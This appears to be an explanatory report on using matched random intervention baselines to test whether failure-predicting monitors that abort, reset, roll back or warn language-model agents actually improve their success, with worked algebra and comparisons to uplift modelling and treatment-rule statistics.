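# Random intervention baselines for testing whether monitoring improves language-model agents

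## How agents are monitored, and why a reset can help without a good monitor

A random intervention baseline is a control for experiments in which a program watches a language-model agent and intervenes when it predicts that the agent will fail. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) reports that a monitor that could restart a guessing game raised a team of agents' success rate from 59.8% to 70.1%, while random restarts raised it to 62.5%. Part of the monitor's gain may therefore not depend on what it detected.

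A language-model agent is a language model in a loop. The model receives a task, writes an action (such as a shell command, a web search or an edit to a file), receives the result and writes the next action. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first step to success, failure or the step limit. Runs are often long, and a failure may not become apparent until a test suite or a grader checks the result at the end, after every step has used computing time. *AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) profiled a single coding run on a laptop that took about ten minutes and more than 30 calls to the model, and heated the graphics processor to nearly 95°C.

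A monitor is a classifier that reads a run in progress and raises an alarm when it predicts failure. The system's response to the alarm is the intervention.

### What a monitor reads

The signal that takes the least extra computation is the set of probabilities a language model produces as it writes. The model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a probability before the software picks one. Low probabilities suggest uncertainty. Pham and colleagues' monitor takes the ten lowest token probabilities at each step, the length of the output, and a measure of how much each step repeats the one before (a sign of a loop), and feeds them to a small decision-tree model. It checks a run once, after a fixed step, and ends the run if success looks unlikely. On hard question-answering and coding tasks, this cut the energy wasted on failures by 15–20% while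 losing less than 5% of the successes.

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, instead used the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that a network passes from layer to layer as it computes the next token. These states hold early signs of failure. The researchers trained linear probes, here logistic regressions, to predict failure from the hidden state at the last token of each action. Each of the first six rounds of interaction has its own probe, and a run ends if its score crosses the threshold in any of those rounds.

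The thresholds are hard to set because a run that would have succeeded has to pass every gate. Two gates that each pass 98% of such runs will together pass 98% if they stop the same ones, but only 96% if they stop different ones. So the team searched for the combination of thresholds that saved the most computation while letting a chosen share of these runs through all six gates. With that share set at 90%, the best results were a 60.2% cut in generated tokens in TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, and a 54.9% cut in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Monitors that used only outward behaviour did barely better than chance in the first round. They became useful around the third or fourth round, when over a third of the runs had already finished.

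Outsiders cannot read a commercial model's hidden states, but they can read the visible trace of the agent's actions and the results. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on traces from 4,867 coding tasks, labelling each stretch of a run by how the run eventually ended. In the main version, five such models score the run at steps 5, 8, 11 and so on, using the step count and the last three pairs of action and result. The system stops the run once the average failure score reaches a threshold. Liang and colleagues set this threshold using past successful runs, so that the system would stop at most about one in twenty of them.

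In a test on 425 runs by GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues with tests, StopLoss kept 99.0% of the would-be successes and lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5%. The saving was small because the monitor caught only 5.0% of the failures. The monitor's main advantage is its low cost. All its checks together cost $0.44, whereas using GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, to judge the same runs cost $33.20. The runs themselves cost $28.44.

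### What follows an alarm

All three of these systems abort, which means they end the run without retrying the task. An abort can save money but can never increase the number of successes. Other interventions try to rescue the task.

A reset returns the task to an earlier state, usually the start, and lets the agent try again. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, define a strict version called a clean restart, which restores the task's original state and gives the new attempt exactly the budget that the interrupted run had left. They count wiping the agent's conversation but keeping its file edits as a separate intervention with its own odds of success.

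*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested two lighter measures. In a rollback, the system undoes the agent's latest action, restores the environment and lets the agent choose again. In a warning, the action stands and the agent receives a message that failure looks likely.

The system can also switch to a different model. In *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a cheap model works on a software issue for a few turns, and a classifier uses those turns to estimate how likely the model is to solve it. If the estimate is too low, a more expensive model restarts the task from the original description.

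Experimenters usually set an intervention budget, which limits interventions by a maximum number, a rate or an exact count. Vasudev and colleagues allowed three interventions in a run of at most 15 actions, and Barbi and colleagues capped resets at one or two. The budget matters because each reset also gives the agent another try.

### What a second attempt is worth

Retrying a task is useful because language models sample their outputs. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every candidate and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so two runs of the same agent on the same task soon diverge. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software should always choose the most likely token and produce identical runs, but in practice the runs still differ. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness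 in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and attributed the remaining variation to factors such as arithmetic rounding and the way servers batch requests. Runs diverged early, often within the first few percent of their tokens, and small differences grew into different strategies.

Repeated attempts at the same task can also have different outcomes. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) examined several large collections of repeated attempts. Between 22% and 41% of model-task pairs, depending on the collection, had both successes and failures. One agent solved one issue from the Django web framework nine times in ten and another issue once in ten, so how much a retry helps depends heavily on the task. In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows,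 four recent models each attempted 25 tasks eight times. The number of tasks with both passes and failures ranged from 11 for Opus to 19 for Gemini and Grok.

Retrying helps, at least for someone who can recognise a success. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of its tasks on a single attempt, but 52.9% at least once in five attempts. For a stronger agent, the figures were 63.5% and 76.2%. Earlier, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) raised the share of issues solved on SWE-bench Lite from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250. All these figures count a task as solved if any attempt solved it. On a benchmark, the successful attempt can be identified from the tests, but an agent in ordinary use often has no such tests.

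If an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on any task, about 50 of 100 runs succeed and 50 fail. Giving every failed task a second attempt adds about 25 successes, which raises the success rate to about 75%.

Suppose instead that the same 50 second attempts are assigned by coin toss, and each new result replaces the old one. About 25 of the replaced runs were failures and 25 were successes. Of the 50 new attempts, 25 succeed, which only makes up for the 25 successes discarded. The 50 runs that were not retried still contain 25 successes, so the total stays at 50%. The agent and the number of retries are the same in both cases, but the first case requires knowing which runs failed. A monitor is meant to supply that information while the run is still unfinished.

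Resetting on a coin flip does not help here because a fresh attempt has the same odds as the run it replaces. Random resets do help when the fresh attempt has better odds. Suppose an agent has 20 steps, and either finishes within ten, which happens half the time, or never finishes. Any run still going at step 11 will fail. A timer that restarts all such runs raises the success rate from 50% to 75%, and restarting a random two in five of them raises it to 60%. Both methods use only the fact that the run has not ended. Jain and Vedam use a case of this kind, together with its mirror image, to prove that no fixed restart time improves every agent. In the mirror image, an agent that always needs exactly 11 steps would succeed if left alone, but a restart after ten leaves it too few steps to finish.

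### What the usual comparison leaves open

The usual test compares a monitored agent with the no-intervention baseline, which is the same agent on the same tasks without a monitor or interventions. This shows whether the whole system beats the bare agent, but it is a poor test of the monitor itself, because the monitored agent also gets extra attempts, usually more computing, and any benefit or harm from the intervention.

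Jain and Vedam use an example to show that the same monitor can help or hurt, depending on how often fresh attempts succeed. Suppose that half of all runs would fail and that a monitor correctly classifies 90% of the runs of each kind. Out of 100 runs, it resets 45 that would have failed and 5 that would have succeeded. If fresh attempts never succeed, the overall success rate is 45%, compared with 50% without a monitor. If fresh attempts succeed 80% of the time, the overall rate is 85%.

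*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restarts a coding agent on an alarm and offers it the file edits from the interrupted run, to use or ignore. With the model Qwen3.6-27B, this raised the share of issues solved from 66.6% to 71.8%. Nearly all of the gain depended on the saved edits, because with the same alarms but a cold restart, which carries nothing over, the agent solved only 66.8%. Cold restarts rescued some failing runs, but they also ruined 27.5% of the runs that the monitor had stopped by mistake, compared with 8.8% when the edits were offered. Differences in compute also make the results harder to interpret, since the system that offered edits used 43.8% more tokens than the unmonitored agent, while the cold restart used only 18.2% more. Restarting the agent at random times and offering it edits in the same way would show how much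 of the five-point gain came from the alarms.

The usual comparison can also underrate a monitor. Vasudev and colleagues had a critic model that separated failures from successes well. For the agent MiniMax-M2.1, it scored a random failing case above a random successful one about nine times in ten. Yet when the critic's alarms triggered rollbacks or warnings, the agent's success on HotPotQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, fell from 64.0% to between 34.7% and 38.5%. Vasudev and colleagues attribute the drop mostly to the agent, which coped very badly with interruption.

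These experiments lack a matched random baseline, a control that keeps the interventions and removes only the monitor's judgement. It uses the same agent, tasks, kind of intervention and budget as the monitored system, but intervenes at random. Both systems get second attempts and are exposed to the side effects of intervening. If the monitored system still does better by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from its choice of which runs to intervene in and when. If the two perform equally well, the monitor's choices are no better than random ones. Son and colleagues plot a similar reference beside their router by shuffling its decisions among the tasks 400 times and showing the average result at each level of cost.

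StopLoss monitored 213 runs by GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Pro, another set of software issues. The monitor stopped 30 of the 69 runs that were going to fail and 40 of the 144 that were going to succeed. Stopping 70 of the same runs at random would have caught about 23 failures and 47 successes, so by reading the traces the monitor stopped about seven more failing runs than random stopping would have.

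## Splitting a gain into the effect of intervening and the effect of choosing

StopLoss never retries a task, so counting the failures and successes it stopped is enough to compare it with random stopping. Resets are harder to judge because every interrupted run gets a new attempt, and some new attempts succeed. For one decision on one task, simple algebra splits a system's gain into the part that comes from giving out extra attempts and the part that comes from giving them to the right runs.

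### The gain from a single decision

Jain and Vedam derive the total gain for a simple case in which an agent is partway through a task and the system can either let the run continue or restart the task with the remaining budget. The continuation success, q, is the probability that the run succeeds if left alone. The restart success, s (p in Jain and Vedam), is the probability that a fresh attempt succeeds within the remaining budget. The monitor's true-positive rate, τ, is the share of runs headed for failure that trigger an alarm, and its false-positive rate, φ, is the share of runs headed for success that do. Each alarm leads to one restart.

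A share 1 − q of the runs would fail. The monitor catches a fraction τ of them, and each of these now succeeds with probability s, which adds (1 − q)τs to the success rate. The monitor also interrupts a fraction φ of the runs that would have succeeded. A restart turns such a run into a failure with probability 1 − s, which costs qφ(1 − s). Runs without an alarm end as they would have anyway. The gain over letting every run continue is therefore

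G = (1 − q)τs − qφ(1 − s)

The formula is exact under three assumptions. First, the restart is clean, meaning nothing from the old run helps or hinders the new one. Second, for a given task and agent, the outcome of the new attempt is independent of the alarm and of how the old run would have ended. Third, the monitor uses none of the agent's budget, since doing so can lower both q and s. Real systems often violate at least one of these assumptions. For example, the system that offered a coding agent the file edits from its interrupted run violates the first.

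The formula is easier to interpret after some rearranging. Let a be the firing rate, here the share of live runs that the monitor resets, so that a = (1 − q)τ + qφ. Then

G = sa − qφ

The new attempts produce sa successes, and the system loses the qφ successes that the replaced runs would have produced. There is a net gain if s is larger than qφ/a, the proportion of alarms that hit runs that would have succeeded. Vasudev and colleagues use a parallel identity with a recovery rate for failing runs and a disruption rate for succeeding ones. In this simple case, those rates equal τs and φ(1 − s), respectively.

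### What a random alarm gains

A random alarm hits failing and succeeding runs equally often, so τ and φ both equal a. The formula then shrinks to

G(random) = a(s − q)

Each random reset replaces a run that succeeds with probability q with one that succeeds with probability s. In the earlier coin-toss example, q and s were both 0.5, so random resets didn't change the chance of success. In the timer example, q was 0 and s was 0.5, so each reset raised the chance of success by 0.5.

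Subtracting the random gain from the monitor's gain leaves the selection gain:

G − a(s − q) = q(a − φ) = q(1 − q)(τ − φ)

The subtraction is elementary algebra that this report adds to Jain and Vedam's identity. The result does not contain s because the monitor and the random alarm reset the same number of runs, and a clean restart has the same chance of success whichever run it replaces. Both therefore gain sa successes from the new attempts. They differ only in the fraction of good runs they interrupt, which is a for the random alarm and φ for the monitor.

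The difference τ − φ, which statisticians call Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for one that does no better than chance. The factor q(1 − q) is the most a perfect monitor can add. This limit is 25 points if half the runs would succeed and 9 points if 90% would. In the timer example it is zero because all the live runs were going to fail, so no monitor could have beaten random restarts at the same rate.

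A low firing rate also limits the selection gain, which cannot exceed qa when a is no larger than the share of failing runs. If half the runs would succeed without a reset, a monitor that fires on 4% of all runs can beat random resets by at most 2 percentage points, even if every alarm is correct.

### One monitor, several restart rates

In Jain and Vedam's example of a monitor that is correct on 90% of runs, q = 0.5, τ = 0.9 and φ = 0.1, so the firing rate is 0.5. The table splits the monitor's gain at four values of s. Gains are in percentage points, relative to leaving every run alone.

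| Restart success (s) | Monitor | Random resets at the same rate | Selection gain | Resetting every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +35 | +15 | 20 | +30 |
| 0.5 | +20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −20 | 20 | −40 |
| 0 | −5 | −25 | 20 | −50 |

In the first row, the monitor leaves 45 good runs untouched and 40 of its 50 restarts succeed, for a total of 85 successes. Random resets leave 25 good runs untouched and 40 of their 50 restarts also succeed, for a total of 65. With no intervention, the total is 50. Resetting half the runs at random would therefore have produced 15 points of the monitor's 35-point gain.

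In the bottom row, the monitor beats random resets by 20 points but still lowers the agent's success rate. Restarts never work there, so every false alarm turns a success into a failure, and correct alarms change nothing. An experimenter who compared the monitor only with random resets would see a large, real advantage and could deploy a system that makes the agent worse.

The StopLoss result on SWE-bench Pro is a real example, with s = 0 because there are no retries. The monitor's false alarms lowered success by 18.8 points, while random stopping at the same rate would have lowered it by about 22.2. For the monitor to be worthwhile, the savings would have to outweigh the 18.8-point loss.

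A monitor that chooses worse than chance can still improve on the bare agent. Suppose it flags 40% of the failing runs and 60% of the succeeding ones. With q = 0.5 and s = 0.8, it raises the success rate by 10 points, but random resets at the same rate would have raised it by 15. An evaluation therefore needs both the no-intervention baseline and the matched random baseline.

### The policy of always resetting

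A system without a monitor might do better than either of those baselines. The random gain, a(s − q), is linear in a, so the best uninformed policy is to reset every run that reaches the decision point if restarting has better odds than continuing, and to reset none if it has worse odds.

Always resetting throws away all the work done so far, but it makes sense when a run that has reached the decision point is less likely to succeed than a new one, as with an agent whose good runs usually finish early. At s = 0.8 in the example, always resetting gains 30 points. The monitor gains 35, which is 20 more than random resets at the same rate but only 5 more than always resetting, which needs no monitor. The monitor does use half as many restarts, which matters if restarts take a lot of time or compute.

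Restarting only the flagged runs beats both always restarting and never restarting when flagged runs are less likely to succeed than a restart and unflagged runs are more likely to. In the example, flagged runs would succeed 10% of the time if left alone and unflagged runs 90% of the time, so the monitor is useful when a restart's success rate, s, is between 0.1 and 0.9. Outside that range, a system does better by ignoring the alarms and treating every run the same way.

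Jain and Vedam also calculate how far a perfect alarm could beat the better of the two extremes, which is the smaller of (1 − q)s and q(1 − s). In the example, this is 10 points at s = 0.8, 25 points at s = 0.5, and nothing at s = 0. Information about a run is most useful when continuing and restarting are equally good on average, because a fixed policy then gets the most individual cases wrong. They recommend that future tests compare a monitor with both continuation and a restart at a fixed time tuned on separate data.

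Medical statisticians routinely compare prediction models with treating all patients and with treating none. *Validation of the Toronto recurrence inference using machine-learning for post-transplant hepatocellular carcinoma* tests models that predict the return of liver cancer after a transplant, and counts a model as clinically useful only where it beats both. *Task-specific experimental design for treatment effect estimation* (2023) plots "always treat" and "never treat" beside a random baseline. It sets the cost of a treatment equal to its average effect, so that random treatment exactly breaks even.

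The same literature has a rule for setting an alarm threshold. *Decision curve analysis revisited* says a doctor should treat a patient if the probability of disease times the profit from treating a sick person exceeds the probability of health times the loss from treating a healthy one. For a clean restart, the profit on a failing run is s and the loss on a succeeding run is 1 − s, so the system should reset a run when its probability of failure is above 1 − s. That threshold is 20% when s = 0.8 and 90% when s = 0.1. A threshold tuned for one agent can therefore be badly wrong for another that recovers less often, even if the monitor predicts failure equally well for both.

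### When some runs benefit more than others

The formulas so far assume that every restart has the same chance of success. This is reasonable for clean restarts on one task, but not when the intervention keeps part of the old run, and mixing easy and hard tasks causes a similar problem. Jain and Vedam give a more general formula without this assumption. Let A be 1 if the alarm fires and 0 otherwise. Let D be the benefit of intervening in a run, meaning its outcome with the intervention minus its outcome without it. For a task that either succeeds or fails, D is 1 if intervening turns failure into success, −1 if it turns success into failure, and 0 if it doesn't change the outcome. The total gain is the average of A × D over all runs.

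A random alarm has no connection with D, so its gain is simply a times the average benefit. The selection gain is what remains:

selection gain = E[A × D] − E[A] × E[D] = Cov(A, D)

E is an average over runs, and Cov is covariance, which is positive when alarms tend to occur in runs with above-average benefit. The expression holds for a rollback, a warning or a switch to another model as well as for a reset. For a clean restart on one task, it reduces to q(1 − q)(τ − φ).

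The covariance depends on the benefit of intervening, and only indirectly on the risk of failure. A high risk of failure doesn't always mean a large benefit. Suppose 100 runs reach the decision point, and a restart keeps the files as they are. Without a restart, 50 runs would succeed, 25 would fail despite having nearly finished the job, and 25 would fail because they have gone badly wrong. A restart ruins 10% of the first group and rescues 80% of the second. It rescues only 20% of the third, because the damage is still in the files.

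A monitor that flags exactly those last 25 runs makes no false alarms, catches half of all the failures, and rescues five runs. Resetting 25 runs at random would on average rescue 6.25 and ruin 1.25, for the same net gain of five, so the selection gain is zero. The formula for clean restarts would give a selection gain of 12.5 points.

Marketers have faced the same problem. *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees* (Radcliffe and Surry, 2011) describes a US Bank mailshot for a high-value product. Mailing every customer was profitable. Mailing only the 30% whom a conventional model rated most likely to buy produced almost no extra sales, because those people would have bought the product anyway. A random 30% would presumably have produced about 30% of the extra sales, so the model was much worse than random selection at generating extra sales, even though it may have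 predicted purchases well. Another model, trained to predict how much a letter would change a customer's likelihood of buying, selected a different 30% who accounted for 90% of the extra sales.

*Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?* (2026), an analysis of home blood pressure monitoring, uses four marketing terms for the possible responses to treatment. Persuadables respond because of the treatment, sure things do well with or without it, lost causes do badly with or without it, and sleeping dogs do worse if treated. For agents, a failing run that a reset would rescue is a persuadable, and a good run that a reset would ruin is a sleeping dog. A failure monitor can distinguish failing runs from good ones, but on its own it cannot show which failing runs are persuadables and which are lost causes.

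Ranking by risk can still be a sensible choice. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues, 2021) points out that learning who benefits from a treatment takes a large and expensive randomised experiment, whereas data for predicting outcomes are often plentiful. When a treatment prevents a bad event, the people at highest risk also have the most to gain, unless they are too sick to help. Agent developers similarly have plenty of finished runs labelled as successes or failures, but far fewer in which someone intervened at random. A failure predictor is therefore a reasonable substitute for a benefit predictor, provided that someone then measures whether the runs it picks benefit from intervention.

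### The same comparison in the statistics of treatment rules

Statisticians have a name for the selection gain. Imai and Li (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules*, consider rules that decide from a person's characteristics whether to treat that person. They define the population average prescriptive effect, or PAPE, as the average outcome under the rule minus the average outcome when the same proportion of people receive the treatment at random. If the rule treats a share a of the population, this is

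PAPE = E[outcome under the rule] − a × E[outcome if treated] − (1 − a) × E[outcome if untreated]

The PAPE is the monitored system's success rate minus that of the matched random baseline, when runs take the place of people and resets take the place of treatments. *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* (Li and Imai, 2024) shows that the PAPE equals the covariance between the rule and the individual benefit of treatment, which is the same expression as above.

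Imai and Li introduced the measure because a rule can have a good average outcome simply by treating many people. In their illustration, a rule that treats 80% of people has a better average outcome than one that treats 20%. But the first rule does worse than treating a random 80%, while the second does better than treating a random 20%. The same problem can arise when comparing two monitors. Let q = 0.5 and s = 0.8. The first monitor resets 10% of runs, all of them real failures, and gains 8 points, of which 5 come from selection. The second resets 80% of runs and gains 23 points, even though it selects slightly worse than chance, flagging 78% of the failures and 82% of the successes.

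The second monitor raises the success rate far more, and a developer who can easily restart runs might reasonably prefer it, although resetting every run would gain 30 points without a monitor. The first is better at identifying which runs to reset. Li and Imai warn that the PAPE is a poor way to rank two rules that treat very different proportions of people, and recommend comparing their average outcomes under the same budget. For monitors, that means adjusting the thresholds until both fire equally often.

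Imai and Li make one exception to the random comparison. They argue that if the treatment does harm on average, the best random rule is to treat nobody, and the average outcome alone is enough to evaluate a rule. This applies at the bottom of the table, where random resets lower performance by 25 points. Doing better than random resets there still shows that the monitor can distinguish between runs, but the comparison that matters for deployment is with leaving the agent alone.

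An experimenter can estimate the PAPE without running the monitored system, by using a coin toss to decide which runs to reset while the monitor only records its alarms. Suppose that 200 runs of the example agent reach the decision point, with s = 0.8, and that the coin toss assigns 100 of them to a restart. The monitor flags 50 runs in each group. Of the 50 flagged runs that are restarted, 40 succeed, and of the 50 unflagged runs that are left alone, 45 succeed. In these 100 runs the coin toss matched the monitor's choice, so together they give an estimated success rate of 85% for the monitored system. The restarted group as a whole succeeds 80% of the time and the other group 50%, so random resets at the monitor's rate would give 65%. The estimated PAPE is the difference, 20 points, the same as before.

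This procedure works for any rule, however it was built, and the same runs can evaluate several monitors. Li and Imai also found that, for some measures, it can be more precise than a new experiment that randomly assigns people to the rule itself.

### Comparing at every budget

Most monitors produce a score, and the firing rate depends on where the developer sets the threshold, so a single comparison covers only one threshold. Marketers cover the whole range with an uplift curve, also called a Qini curve. They rank people by score, treat a growing share of them from the top down, and plot the cumulative extra sales against the share treated. In the version that Radcliffe and Surry describe, a diagonal line shows the effect of random targeting. The curve's height above the diagonal is the selection gain from treating that share.

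For a monitor, the left end of the curve is the no-intervention baseline and the right end is the policy of always resetting. The curve and the diagonal meet at both ends because resetting no runs or all runs leaves nothing to choose. If the curve peaks before the right end, resetting some of the lowest-ranked runs makes results worse. In one of Radcliffe and Surry's examples, targeting the 80% of customers a model ranks highest produces more sales than targeting all of them, because the marketing puts off the customers ranked last.

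Their example also shows that the better of two models can depend on the share of customers targeted. When each model targets its top 20% of customers, Model 1 produces about 450 extra sales, compared with 380 for Model 2. Above 40%, Model 2 produces more. If reaching each 1% of customers costs $1,000 and each extra sale brings in $150, Model 1's profit peaks at about $62,000 when it targets 40% of customers, and Model 2's peaks at $70,500 when it targets 60%. A developer who knows the cost of a restart and the value of a solved task could choose a monitor and its threshold in the same way.

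The Qini coefficient summarises the curve as the area between it and the diagonal. Surry and Radcliffe (2011), in *Quality measures for uplift models*, prove that this area, too, is a covariance, between the benefit of treatment and a person's place in the ranking. For clean restarts on one task, it has a simple relation to the AUROC, the usual score for failure monitors. The AUROC is the probability that a monitor rates a random failing run as riskier than a random succeeding one, and 0.5 is chance. The curve's height above the diagonal is q(1 − q)(τ − φ) at each threshold, and adding this up over all firing rates from 0 to 1 gives

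area = q(1 − q)(AUROC − 0.5)

With q = 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.9, the selection gain averages 10 points across all firing rates. The formula again doesn't include restart success. In this simple setting, the AUROC is therefore a fair measure of how well a monitor chooses, but not of whether intervening is a good idea. This is consistent with Vasudev and colleagues' finding that a critic with a high AUROC still made agents worse, although they used rollbacks and warnings rather than clean restarts.

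A developer may not want an average over all firing rates. Yadlowsky and colleagues show that the Qini coefficient gives equal weight to the top and the bottom of the ranking, but a system that can reset only one run in twenty will never use most of that ranking. They describe an alternative that gives much more weight to the first few people treated, and a simpler one that compares the average benefit among, say, the top 5% with the average for everyone. Imai and Li's version of the area allows for a rule that treats no one below a minimum score, even when more people could be treated.

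Yadlowsky and colleagues applied their measures to two large trials of blood pressure treatment and found no significant evidence that the benefit varied between patients. If the benefit doesn't vary, no rule for choosing whom to treat can beat choosing at random, however accurately it predicts who will fall ill. They did find clear variation in a large marketing trial.

A reset late in a run may waste far more computation than an early one. *Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs* (2021) handles unequal costs by putting money on the horizontal axis instead of the share treated. The random baseline is still a straight line, and its slope is the average benefit divided by the average cost. *Qini Curves for Multi-Armed Treatment Rules* (Sverdrup, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends the curves to several treatments with different costs, and tests the best combination against a rule that ignores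 individual characteristics. Choosing whether to warn an agent, roll it back or reset it is the same kind of problem.

### More than one decision in a run

This algebra concerns a single decision, but many monitors check a run repeatedly. Both q and s change as the run goes on and the budget shrinks, and an early intervention affects whether there is anything left to decide later. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment for this situation in *Knowing When to Intervene*. Each time a customer service agent for a simulated shop proposed a tool call, such as looking up or cancelling an order, they flipped a coin to decide whether a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, would review it. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or ask the customer for more information. Calls that weren't reviewed went ahead.

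They distinguish the effect of one review when later reviews remain random from its effect when no further reviews follow. Neither effect can be summed over a run to give the gain from a whole policy, because each review can change which calls the agent makes next. They therefore used 2,280 runs with coin-flip reviews to estimate the gains of nine whole policies over never reviewing, for an agent based on GPT-5 nano. One such policy was to review every call that retrieves order details. All nine estimates were positive. As a check, they also ran each policy directly 456 times, and those estimates were positive too.

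Those gains correspond to G, the total. On average, reviews helped this agent both on calls that read records and on calls that changed them, so random reviews would probably have helped too. The nine results show that the policies are better than no reviews, but not how much of each gain comes from choosing which calls to review.

Review may help some calls more than others. In ToolSandbox, a simulated phone environment, reviewing the same agent's calls to time and calculation tools raised its score by an estimated 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). For one of those tools, which builds a timestamp from a date and a time, the estimate was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). The analysis covered many tools without correcting for multiple comparisons, so the timestamp result should be tested in a new experiment. If it replicates, a monitor that sent timestamp calls for review would have a selection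 gain over one that picked time and calculation calls at random.

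## How to build the random baseline, and what to match

Testing whether monitoring improves an agent requires a matched random baseline. The baseline can rarely match the number, timing, cost and wording of the monitor's interventions all at once, and each choice of what to match changes what a difference between the monitored and random groups means.

### Why old logs are rarely enough

Logs of unmonitored runs can replace expensive live runs for testing a monitor that only aborts, such as StopLoss, but not one that resets. A log shows how the run ended without a reset at step 12, but not how the new attempt would have gone. Sawarni and colleagues point out that such logs can be used to identify possible good moments to intervene, but not to establish what intervening would have done.

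Logs from a monitored system contain resets only from moments when the monitor's score was above its threshold. A random baseline intervenes mostly at other moments, where the logs have no examples of resets. This violates a condition statisticians call positivity, which requires that the system that produced the data had some chance of taking any action the policy under study might take in the same situation.

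Sawarni and colleagues met this condition by flipping a coin before every tool call, so an analyst could use their logs to evaluate both a random policy and a monitor. The method is harder to use on long runs, because fair coin flips match a given plan at all 20 decisions of a 20-decision run only about once in a million runs. The team therefore modelled how the effect of a review depends on the run's history, and the results are reliable only if the model has the right form. In their retail test, the gain measured in live runs fell inside the model's interval for eight of nine review policies.

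If a restart is clean, meaning it carries nothing over, a developer with many logged runs of each task can estimate its chance of success directly from those logs. For example, if a restart at step 12 leaves 18 steps, its chance of success is the chance that a fresh run solves the task within 18 steps. This method fails if the agent sees its remaining budget and behaves differently, and it does not work for warnings or rollbacks at all.

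### From a frozen monitor to a live comparison

The experimenter first freezes the monitor, its threshold, the intervention and the cap, then tests them on tasks that weren't used to build them. Agarwal and Jain (2026) froze their setup unusually carefully in *FIRE*. Their system watches an agent working in a computer terminal and sends it a short instruction when the agent reaches a state that preceded past failures, such as trying to stop after launching a server that will shut down with the session. Before the first test run, they fixed the task list, the randomised schedule and the code for every condition, and recorded digital fingerprints that would expose any later change. However, their test tasks came from the collection they had used to develop the rules, so the results may not carry over to new tasks.

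Next, the experimenter runs the monitored system on the held-out tasks and records the task, step, message and cost of every intervention. The interventions have to be switched on, because each one changes what happens afterwards. Vasudev and colleagues found that a rollback at the first step often made an agent abandon a correct answer and try something else, which set off more alarms until the budget of three was used up. Scoring the runs without intervening would have produced a different count.

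The numbers for the random triggers come from the record. A script draws the triggers using a fixed random seed before the comparison runs begin, so nobody can adjust them after seeing results. Several draws are better than one, because a single draw can be lucky.

The agent then runs live with the random triggers. The agent version, tasks, intervention code and limits should be the same in every group, and the groups should run side by side because results can shift between launches of identical code. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested ways of rescuing a simulated robot controlled by a model that turns images and instructions into movements. Across eleven separate launches of identical code on the same 324 trials, the unassisted robot's success rates spread over 14.5 percentage points. Chance alone would have produced a spread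 of about 9 points, and the team could not explain the rest. If an experimenter ran the monitor one week and the random baseline the next, a difference of this size could be mistaken for the monitor's skill. Agarwal and Jain randomised the order of the conditions within each round and decided in advance when to replace an attempt lost to a provider's fault.

The no-intervention baseline belongs in the same batch, and is worth running twice if anyone plans to count rescued runs. On the one task where the robot's rescue system helped, 63.5% of the trials that had failed without it succeeded with it, but 43.2% of the same failed trials succeeded when Sheng and colleagues reran the robot unassisted.

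Finally, the experimenter counts the cost of running the monitor. A random trigger costs almost nothing, while a monitor can cost more than the agent, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it judged the StopLoss runs. The same money would have paid for a second attempt at every task. If the agent works under a time limit, any delay from the monitor should count against that limit.

### What each match isolates

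The table lists the quantities an experimenter can hold equal. Some are easy to match at the same time, such as the exact count and the wording.

| What both groups share | What can still produce a difference |
|---|---|
| Cap on interventions | Which runs, when, and how many interventions each group actually uses |
| Average firing rate | Which runs and when, plus chance differences in the number |
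| Exact count | Which runs and when |
| Distribution over steps | Which of the runs that reached a given step |
| Count per task | Which attempts at the same task, and when |
| Total tokens or turns | How well each group uses its computing, including how many interventions it buys |
| Wording of the message | Which runs and when, but not the text |

A shared cap on interventions is the weakest of these, because a selective monitor may use far fewer interventions than a random policy under the same cap. Vasudev and colleagues used a 15-action limit and a cap of three interventions. In that setup, a random policy that fires on 20% of steps will intervene at least once in 96% of runs that last all 15 steps, and one that fires on half the steps will typically use all three interventions by about step six.

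The main experiments by Vasudev and colleagues had no random group, but a smaller one did. In that experiment, the agent Qwen-3-8B solved 57.0% of HotPotQA questions alone, 51.0% with the critic, and 49.0% with random rollbacks at the critic's rate. It solved 48.3% with rollbacks on a random 20% of steps and 41.7% with rollbacks on a random half. The critic therefore looks 9 points better than random rollbacks on half the steps, but 2 points better than random rollbacks at its own rate. Only the second comparison is fair, because the rates match, and a 2-point difference is small for a test on 100 questions.

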